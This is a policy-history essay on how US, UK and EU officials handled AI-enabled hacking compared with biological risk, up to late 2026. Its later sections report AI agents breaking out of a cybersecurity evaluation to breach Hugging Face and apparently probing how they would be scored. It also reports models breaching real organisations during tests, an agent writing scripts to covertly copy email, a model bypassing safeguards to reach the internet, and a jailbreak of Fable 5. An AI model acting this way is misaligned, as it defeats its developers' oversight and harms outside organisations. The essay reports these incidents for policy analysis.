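| **Cyber Resilience Act**, EU, proposed in 2022, law from 2024 | Makes manufacturers design connected products securely and fix their flaws | The same duty to fix flaws, whoever finds them |

Congress had also divided cyber issues among its committees. The homeland security committees oversaw CISA, the armed services committees oversaw Cyber Command, the intelligence committees oversaw the National Security Agency, and the judiciary committees wrote the law on computer crime. Each could hold hearings on part of AI hacking without examining the whole problem.

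These bodies and laws protect targets, pursue attackers or, in the case of the Cyber Resilience Act, improve the products that attackers exploit. None of them had the job of deciding whether a company could release an AI model.

Even some researchers who wanted governments to prepare for an AI catastrophe looked to existing cyber bodies to deal with hacking. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, October 2023) proposed that CISA assess, every year or two, how frontier models might affect the ten most vulnerable "national critical functions". It also proposed that MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, expand its database of attacks on AI models to cover attacks that use them. The second proposal suggests that the cyber field had started to deal with AI as software that someone might hack, but had done less about AI as something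 that might help a hacker.

### AI as an addition to existing programmes

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the same bias. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it acknowledged that better coding models would help both attackers and defenders. It then gave most of the resulting work to the cyber agencies:

- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. Banks, hospitals and other industries have had such centres since President Clinton's 1998 directive encouraged them.
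- The department would also issue guidance on weaknesses and threats specific to AI.
- Agencies would tell companies about known AI flaws through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms".
- CISA would amend its instructions for handling incidents, so that agencies' security chiefs had to consult their AI chiefs.

Much of this concerns the security of AI systems. A bank might worry, for example, that someone will corrupt the data used to train its fraud detector. Solving that problem would not stop a general-purpose model from helping a thief break into the bank. To counter hacking *by* AI, Trump's AI plan mainly encouraged infrastructure operators to adopt AI tools for defence. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* also noted that the plan built on earlier efforts to make AI products "secure by design".

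The plan also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But it required no action if the results were worrying, whether the risk was from cyberattacks or from these weapons. It left the decision to release models that anyone can download "fundamentally up to the developer".

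The cyber strategy that President Trump released on 6 March 2026, a month before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, was even more conventional. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of its six pillars "mirrors previous governmental policies". The strategy presents AI as a means of defending federal networks and as a technology in which America should stay ahead. According to CPO Magazine, a trade publication, it also called for better protection of AI data centres and rapid adoption of AI agents in cyber defence. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* reported that the strategy created no new regulatory obligations for universities and colleges.

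The similarity to earlier strategies is limited evidence, because the document is only seven pages long and almost any national cyber strategy will promise to protect infrastructure and train more staff. Its one bold idea was to use private companies against hackers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the administration planned new incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that nobody had settled who would approve the targets or what legal protection the companies would have. Officials were therefore willing to try something new in cyber policy, but they directed it at attackers rather than at AI models.

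By then, relying on existing agencies was official policy for AI as a whole. A separate White House framework, also from March 2026, "explicitly rejects" a new federal AI regulator and assigns oversight to existing agencies, according to law.co.il's *Trump Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy and AI Policy* (2026). This complicates the explanation, because the framework applied to biology as much as to hacking and so can't account for the difference between them. It also suggests that opposition to new AI rules may have come first, since a government that doesn't want them has a good reason to say that existing agencies can cope.

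The cyber agencies kept their usual approach after Mythos first alarmed officials. At a Washington breakfast in May 2026, reported by the trade outlet MeriTalk, Paul Lyons, a senior cyber official at the Pentagon, called Mythos a "watershed moment" and predicted "revolutionary warfare". Nick Polk, of the White House budget office, said that attackers still had to get into a network first, so agencies should keep working on basic defences such as checking users' identities. He added that the government's chief information officer wanted to speed up FedRAMP, the process that clears cloud services for government use, so that agencies could start testing frontier models.

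Lyons saw a change in warfare, and Polk saw a need for better logins and faster procurement. Both responses were reasonable given their jobs. They were also speaking at a cybersecurity event, where nobody would expect a proposal to restrict AI companies. Other parts of the government did briefly restrict models a month later.

The agencies also may not have had the staff for the extra work. EDUCAUSE noted that when the strategy came out, the administration had no detailed plan for how CISA would carry out its responsibilities with its "current limited capacity". Sabin (2026), in *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*, reported that CISA had lost people to widespread buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term. By November 2026 it was processing about 400 candidates and planned to hire at least 600 more. The National Cyber Director had left, and the president's AI chief, Jay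 Clayton, was filling in. An agency can therefore be officially responsible for a danger but unable to do much about it, and its existence may still reassure other officials that someone is handling the problem.

### Who gets to define an issue

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have studied why policy in most fields barely changes for years and then changes very quickly. Governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at a time. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that governments therefore leave most issues to communities of specialists, who make small adjustments out of public view.

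If one interest dominates such a community, they call it a "policy monopoly". It consists of institutions responsible for the issue and a widely accepted "policy image", a mixture of facts and emotional appeals that makes the arrangement seem right. American nuclear power is their example. While people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, a small group of insiders controlled the policy. When opponents spread an image of danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene and the monopoly began to collapse.

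By 2023, officials and companies had mostly settled on seeing hacking as a permanent problem that competent organisations manage with software fixes, backups and staff training. On that view, security professionals are the right people to deal with it, and the release of an AI model is at most one factor among many. Someone who sees AI hacking as a possible catastrophe will also want to hear from other people, including those who decide what AI companies may sell.

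Cyber policy fits the idea of a shared image well, but it was hardly a monopoly, because dozens of agencies, committees and firms competed over it. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that in a system with so many places to make decisions, people who fail in one place can try another. California and New York legislated on catastrophic AI risks, but they limited their cyber clause to attacks without meaningful human oversight. There is no sign that cyber agencies opposed those laws to protect their own authority, and legislators seem to have chosen the narrow clause without pressure from them.

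The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can explain quiet years by a stable image and a burst of activity by the image's collapse. One of their own cases shows the difficulty. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings had all risen together, and Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which was the main cause. The rush of official activity after Mythos fits a similar pattern, as would almost any sudden change in policy.

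### Treating hacking as a question for technicians

Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more specific account of cyber policy well before frontier models existed. They drew on the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who argue that calling something a security threat is a political act. An audience that accepts the claim will tolerate emergency measures it would otherwise reject.

In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) identified three habits of argument in debates about cybersecurity, including the use of disaster scenarios in which a single attack sets off a chain of failures. Another was the appeal to everyday experience, such as credit card fraud, which made those scenarios more believable and made ordinary people responsible for prevention. They quoted the 2003 American strategy, which told everyone who depends on cyberspace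 to "secure the part that they own".

They called the third habit "technification", which means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, while assuming that everyone already agrees on the aim. The public and most politicians then have little to contribute. Few people will argue against more secure networks, so the discussion moves straight to how to achieve them.

AI hacking raises political questions, such as how much hacking ability a private company should be free to sell and who should pay when a customer misuses it. Company policies and official tests largely turned these into questions that could be measured, such as how many steps of an attack a model could complete or how much time it could save an expert. The measurements are useful, but a test showing that a model can take over a simulated network does not settle whether the company should be allowed to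 release it.

However, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought that technical language and alarm often reinforced each other, because experts had the authority to tell the public about dangers it could not judge for itself. They believed that advocates had already made cyber a national security issue, citing among other evidence a presidential commission in 1996 and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. If they were right, handing hacking to experts changed who spoke and what they spoke about, without necessarily making anyone less worried.

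The idea also fits poorly with the case of biology. Few ministers could judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus was any good, and the companies' tests for biological risk are as technical as their tests for hacking. Yet the biological warning reached prime ministers and presidents. Technification is much better at explaining why the debate on AI hacking turned so quickly to defences and tests than why biology caused more alarm.

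### Offices that did examine the models

Existing cyber agencies did not absorb the whole issue. Britain's AI Security Institute, a new body separate from the NCSC, had been studying the models themselves since 2023, but it raised no general alarm before 2026, when its results became dramatic. Since the institute had both the job of studying the models and access to them, weak evidence explains the lack of alarm in this case better than the idea that existing agencies and industry were already handling the issue.

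Europe is a second problem for the explanation. With NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU arguably had the most extensive cyber rules of the three, but its AI Act's Code of Practice for model developers still covered large-scale cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 had likewise required American developers to report on their models' hacking ability while giving other work to the cyber agencies.

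These examples limit the claim considerably. Existing agencies did not prevent governments from asking questions about the models, but they gave officials many measures they could take without answering those questions. In the United States, those measures came to dominate.

### Biology had institutions too

The strongest objection to the crowded-field explanation is that biology was a crowded field too. If established institutions are enough to dull alarm, biology should have caused very little. States have banned biological weapons by treaty since the 1970s, and no comparable ban covers cyberattacks. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) describes how the American biodefence strategy of 2022 divided its work among fifteen federal agencies. The health department led on pandemics, the Pentagon on biological weapons and the agriculture department on crops and livestock. By Nabi's figures, Congress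 provided about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in the 2024 financial year.

One reply is that existing health agencies were built to deal with natural diseases. According to Nabi, the government's genetic surveillance looks for natural variants of known diseases, so it would miss an engineered pathogen that resembled none of them. Health agencies also lacked the mandate and expertise to vet AI tools for designing biological molecules. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released one such tool, Evo 2, for anyone to download, and no law required the government to review it first. On this view, people noticed the risks of combining AI and biology because no existing agency was responsible for them.

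But this reply applies equally to hacking, since CISA had no power to vet AI models either. The two fields differ more in what their agencies could do after a model is released. A cyber agency can deal with the results one flaw or intrusion at a time, as in the hospital example, whereas a health agency might have nothing to work on until an outbreak.

Nabi describes absorption in biology too, complaining that the US government treats engineered weapons and natural pandemics as one problem and spends its money on vaccines and disease surveillance when it should also be monitoring orders for genetic material. His article argues for a reorganisation, so he has reason to dwell on the government's failures. But if his description is right, officials folded AI-designed pathogens into an existing programme, much as they did with AI hacking, and biology still remained the standard example of an AI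 catastrophe. Absorption alone therefore can't explain why hacking didn't become the standard example.

### Was DNA screening the difference?

Biology may have had a different advantage in that officials could adopt a specific measure, screening orders for synthetic DNA. Nabi calls this screening the most important choke point for preventing biological weapons.

The health department published a framework for screening gene synthesis orders in 2023, and an industry consortium with about 80% of the world's capacity already cooperated voluntarily, but there was no general legal duty to screen. Officials who became worried about AI in 2023 therefore found a measure that specialists had already designed and many companies partly followed.

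DNA screening was also unusually acceptable to an administration opposed to AI regulation, because the burden would fall on DNA suppliers and the laboratories that buy from them. The requirement does not limit what an AI company can build or sell. The AI Action Plan attacked President Biden's order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime", but it kept his idea of tying research funding to DNA screening and called for enforcement where the government had relied on laboratories' own assurances.

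Even so, progress was slow. In February 2026 Nabi still described screening as "voluntary, fragmented, and inadequate", with commercial customers free to buy from companies that did not screen. AI had also made screening harder. In a study he cites, published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI to produce 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, and several screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught 97% of the variants. Screening had the support of two rival administrations but was still not binding on most customers after more than two years, so having a narrow measure available does not guarantee quick action.

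Hacking had no equivalent to DNA screening. Fixing software requires work from thousands of companies and millions of users, so a law that made them all do it faster would be broad and expensive. Limiting access to the most capable AI models would be closer to screening, because only a few companies make them. But that would have put the burden on AI developers, and before 2026 few models were good enough at hacking to justify it.

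Biosecurity also had advocates in place. The MIT classroom exercise that helped to alarm governments in 2023 came from a group led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who was already campaigning for universal DNA screening. The AI warning gave people like him a new argument for their proposals. Cybersecurity had far more professionals, but most of them worked on fixing software, sharing warnings and catching criminals, and AI gave them more reasons to ask for those things. This plausibly explains why concern about biology turned into a clear request. However, the explanation depends on only a few people and organisations, and it accounts for the policies better than for why heads of government believed the warning.

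### What industry said and what it stood to gain

Security companies publicly welcomed the government's approach. Dave Gerry, head of Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws, praised the AI Action Plan's information-sharing centre and its emphasis on secure design, SecureWorld reported. Trend Micro, which sells security software, commended the White House for its 2026 cyber strategy. John Watters, head of the security firm iCOUNTER, told CPO Magazine that the strategy covered "common objectives of prior administrations", but he welcomed its promise of more government help for companies.

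A security firm earns more when customers fear attacks, so long as it can sell them a defence. It earns nothing directly from a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market. Rubrik, for example, sells backup and recovery systems and hosted the Washington breakfast in May 2026. Travis Rosiek, its technology chief for the public sector, said there that AI would give anyone with an internet connection "nation-state capable tools with no training" and that even fully patched organisations would be exposed. He urged them to build up their ability to recover, as MeriTalk reported.

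Rosiek may well be right, and better recovery would help against many kinds of attack, but he was not playing down the danger. If vendors influenced the debate, they probably made officials more worried about AI hacking and more inclined to address it with products. Some in the industry also wanted firmer government action. Chad Cragle, the security chief at Deepwatch, told SecureWorld that the country needed a single cybersecurity framework and "real consequences" for attacks on critical infrastructure.

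In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would make software makers liable for insecure products, but none passed while Biden was president. Trump's strategy promised to streamline cyber regulation. Software makers have an obvious reason to resist liability, although that does not show that they caused this outcome. Liability might also give them a reason to support limits on AI, because a company that had to pay for every serious flaw in its products might be glad if fewer attackers had a model that could find them. Without liability, customers bear much of the cost of an attack, so software makers have less reason to care who can use the models.

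AI companies may have had the strongest reason to treat hacking and biology differently. They sell models to programmers, whose ordinary work overlaps with hacking, so strict limits on hacking would inconvenience many paying customers. Far fewer customers need help with dangerous viruses. This would explain why Anthropic and xAI set thresholds for biological weapons but not for hacking, though the explanation is inferred from their business. The closest documented position is the Frontier Model Forum's request that developers weigh the benefits to defenders.

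The evidence that industry steered governments away from limits is weak. Companies' public statements and obvious commercial interests don't show that any company asked officials to treat AI hacking as an ordinary security problem. Lobbying records or companies' responses to government consultations might show that, though some consultations would reveal only one side. Under the AI Action Plan, for example, officials were to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, a question that invites complaints about existing rules more than suggestions for new ones.

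Industry may not have needed to persuade the Trump administration. In June 2026, after Mythos, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still said that government should partner with innovators, "not stifle them". Officials who already believed that would have preferred advice, information sharing and better defences even if no company had asked for them.

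## Did cyber become the entry point after April 2026?

The Trump administration did not want to regulate AI, so its reaction to Mythos Preview is a fairly demanding test of whether better evidence of AI hacking could change officials' minds. Officials in Washington and London responded within days, but that does not show they expected a catastrophe.

### Banks and businesses in April

On Tuesday 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of America's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and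 Goldman Sachs.

Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources inferred from Powell's presence at the meeting that officials feared that kind of damage. If they were right, the officials were close to treating hacking as catastrophic, because a society could not readily absorb a collapse of its banks.

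Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, gave a milder account on the record. He told Fox News that Bessent "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them", as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. Regulators had for some years required banks to hold capital against losses from cyberattacks, lawsuits and dishonest employees. In that respect, the meeting was an urgent version of something bank supervisors already did.

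Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had its own reasons for the delay, so it is hard to know how much the officials influenced it. Still, a senior adviser in an administration that disliked AI rules was now presenting a delayed release as part of the government's work to keep people safe.

Other central banks reacted too. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England planned to meet banks and insurers.

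British ministers addressed a much wider audience on 15 April, when Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the most serious attacks had until then depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do that work. They cited the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was far better at attacking systems than any model the institute had tested before. They added that models' abilities were doubling every four months, up from every eight months previously.

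After that alarming opening, the ministers advised companies to take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". They said boards should discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. They also advised companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software and strong passwords, and to sign up for free warnings from the NCSC. Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave similar advice to the essential services it oversees. Natalie Black's *Letter to operators of an essential service* said Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's advice, including a new note on frontier AI.

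This was sensible advice, since most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses whether or not AI is involved. A letter to businesses is an unlikely place to propose rules for AI developers, but Kendall and Jarvis also described the government's plans: a bill to protect critical services, a national cyber action plan and further testing by the AI Security Institute. None of these would restrict a model. The ministers accepted that the evidence had changed dramatically but relied on the institutions and remedies they already had, which broadly fits the crowded-field explanation.

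### The June order on seeing models before release

In late May President Trump abruptly postponed signing an order on advanced AI, after the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

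In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Cooperation was voluntary. Developers could ask whether a model they were building qualified, give officials early access to it, and work with officials to choose which outside organisations would get it next. The 30 days of early access came before the model went to those organisations, so the public release might be months later. If a company planned to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September, for instance, officials could have it from early August.

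President Biden's 2023 order had treated hacking and biological weapons as equal concerns. Trump's order considered only models' hacking ability and did not mention biology. Hacking had therefore moved ahead of biology in the federal government's main order on frontier models, although the order was about cybersecurity and officials could still deal with biology elsewhere.

The order contains no language about mass death or the breakdown of society. Trump wrote of "new national security considerations", and most of his instructions were about defending networks:

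- CISA, the civilian cyber agency, had 30 days to issue binding instructions that would speed up the defence of civilian government systems.
- The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- The Attorney General would give priority to prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers.
- CISA would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

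Under the last of these instructions, officials would help spread the same models they had classified as dangerous. They clearly thought the models' value to defenders justified this, and wanted to choose who got them first.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the order's novelty, because the administration had already told a unit of the Commerce Department, in the AI Action Plan of 2025, to evaluate frontier models with their developers. The order's classified threshold and early-access period were new.

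Both were voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He had asked companies for early access because of concern about hacking, but he did not require them to give it.

### Two weeks without Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two AI models, using a different law.

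Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos but had extra safeguards, which the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described in its commentary *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). An older, weaker model answered requests that touched on hacking, biology, chemistry or copying Fable 5's abilities into another model.

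On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting the Mythos or Fable models anywhere, or making them available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied to foreign customers in New York and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night.

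Published accounts of the reason for the directive differ but can mostly be reconciled. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon had warned senior White House officials about such a "jailbreak" the same day. Reuters, in a report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), found a broader reason in the letter, which was Lutnick's fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

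A bypass would explain why officials no longer trusted the safeguards, and they would have expected foreign intelligence services to exploit it. A general fear of foreign spies would also fit Anthropic's complaint that it had received no details. Hacking is the most likely worry, but the safeguards also covered biology and chemistry, and Lutnick's stated reason was about who might use the models rather than what they might do with them.

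In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the export-control action plausible but the facts unclear. A congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), described the action as an apparently "significant new application" of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry.

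Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. He had examined the "diversion risks" and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases.

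This intervention was much stronger than the one that followed the warnings about pandemics, because none of the biological measures in Biden's 2023 order had taken a commercial model off the market. But it is weaker evidence of what officials believed. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military use of Claude. The Stimson Center raises the possibility that officials were partly punishing a company that would not comply. That can't be the whole explanation, because officials also held up OpenAI's latest model that month. However, export controls are traditionally used to keep powerful tools from rival armies, and officials could use them that way without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

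### AI agents attack Hugging Face

Until July, officials had been dealing with misuse. They worried that criminals or foreign states would get hold of a model, and they tried to prevent this while companies fixed their software. Then in July, AI agents carried out a serious attack that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI was testing how well a group of its agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents left the test and broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, nearly a week after the attack ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In an August technical report, OpenAI called its models' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

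An independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how their test would score them, though early accounts suggested they were looking for the answers. Either way, they were pursuing a goal related to the one OpenAI had given them, by means that OpenAI had not allowed.

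Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but was not certain.

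These incidents were cyberattacks, or preparations for one, so they belong as much to the history of AI hacking as to that of AI escaping control. The Hugging Face attack also resembles the narrow case that California and New York had already written into law, in which a model attacks with no meaningful human oversight. However, the known harm was far below the laws' thresholds.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the government's response to Mythos. Officials can reduce misuse by controlling who gets a model and when, but that does little good if the model does harm while its developer is testing it. A 30-day review before release would come too late, and a rule about foreign customers would not apply.

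People outside government drew the larger conclusion most readily. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI escaping human control, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems, and that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations presented its first report on AI risks in September. The report treated loss of control as a practical matter, by which it meant that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

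Washington's policy researchers took up the same theme. On 21 September the think tank's site carried the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026). Scholars at another think tank debated a question that would once have seemed out of place there, in Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*

Elected officials reacted more narrowly. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The inquiry concerned one company's conduct, and Hawley could have opened it without believing that AI might cause a wider catastrophe.

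The older argument about defence also continued. On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They warned that attackers might soon use AI for sophisticated attacks on targets such as hospitals and technology companies, and that defenders had limited time to prepare. This was still a warning about misuse, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

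### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. All three proposals concern how companies build and supervise their models, and none is a cyber measure in the usual sense. In April, officials had mostly told potential victims to protect themselves.

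Hacking was still central to the danger Amodei described. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, a scenario that combines a cyberattack with a loss of control. Ciaran Martin had dismissed this warning for lack of a mechanism. If Amodei was counting from September, the period runs to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. The Hugging Face attack makes the first part of the scenario easier to believe, because it involved hundreds of agents acting together without permission. It is much weaker evidence for the rest, because breaking into one company for two and a half days is far easier than holding a large share of the world's computers while their owners try to take them back.

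Within two days, President Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported that month. On 29 September, however, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026).

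The accord and the June order address different concerns. In June officials wanted to know how well a model could hack, so that they could prepare the likely targets. By late September they wanted companies to show that they had their own systems under control, which is closer to what Amodei had asked for. This fits the idea that the summer's incidents broadened the official view of AI risk. But the president gave up little by signing an unenforceable promise, and signing it also gave him a reason not to support a law.

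### The November outages

In October, researchers using AI revealed a series of serious software flaws, and organisations everywhere hurried to install fixes. In mid-November, several large American organisations suffered failures within about a week of each other. Many people suspected a cyberattack, or at least a common cause.

| Organisation | What went wrong | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal Aviation Administration** | Flights stopped across the country | Routers flooded its systems with data |
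| **JPMorgan Chase** | Customers lost some services | A software bug in the bank's own hardware, unrelated to hacking |
| **Microsoft** | Users lost access to Outlook | A problem during an earlier network upgrade, unrelated to hacking or AI |
| **National Security Agency** | An internal classified network failed intermittently | Staff were installing fixes for a flaw in the web language PHP |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that these were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes. "They are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack," he said, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). He added that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems more often, and that taking systems down and bringing them back up is risky.

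Mother Jones found only one outage, the NSA's, that anyone had publicly and explicitly tied to AI. That link is slightly uncertain. Mother Jones reported that researchers found the flaw with heavy help from AI, but the cybersecurity news site The Record, as summarised by The Vanguard USA, said it was still unknown whether AI or people had found it.

Other reports connected AI to more of the failures. Two unnamed people told the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages seemed to come from rapid patching with AI. A Wall Street Journal article, republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, also blamed the outages on fixes for flaws that AI had discovered. Microsoft and JPMorgan had said otherwise. A company might describe an upgrade as unrelated to AI even if it had rushed the upgrade for fear of flaws found by AI, but nobody has shown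 that this happened.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's minority leader, thought the timing was "too coincidental". He wanted a special team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report to Congress by 1 December. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, planned a call to suggest that companies tell customers before taking systems offline for large updates. He stressed that he was not pressuring them. His department's cyber agency, CISA, had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office. Mullin did not directly answer when asked whether those cuts had been a mistake.

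The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI hacking had become a catastrophe. No public evidence showed an attack, and at most some organisations had disrupted themselves while trying to prevent one. The outages are better evidence of the political mood, because seven months after Mythos, senior politicians saw a run of technical failures and immediately suspected something larger. Officials still treated the failures as a maintenance problem, and going by the stated causes, they were probably right.

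The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, left soon afterwards. He had helped lead the response to Mythos and had implemented the June order, so his departure might look like a punishment for the outages. Accounts of it conflict:

- Reuters reported that the administration had fired him, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*.
- Someone familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job.
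- Someone close to Cairncross told Politico that he had resigned, as Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour* recounts.
- Trump told reporters only that he had not thought Cairncross was "good enough".

A White House official said the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had begun looking for someone to replace Cairncross in his own first week. If so, the outages may have had little to do with the decision to replace him. Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome regulation. The administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. She could serve only in an acting capacity unless the Senate confirmed her.

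### Calls for a power to halt development

By the end of November the companies were asking for more than officials had offered. In another essay, published on 30 November, Amodei urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

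Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to improve later ones. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, paused most training and testing of its most capable models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

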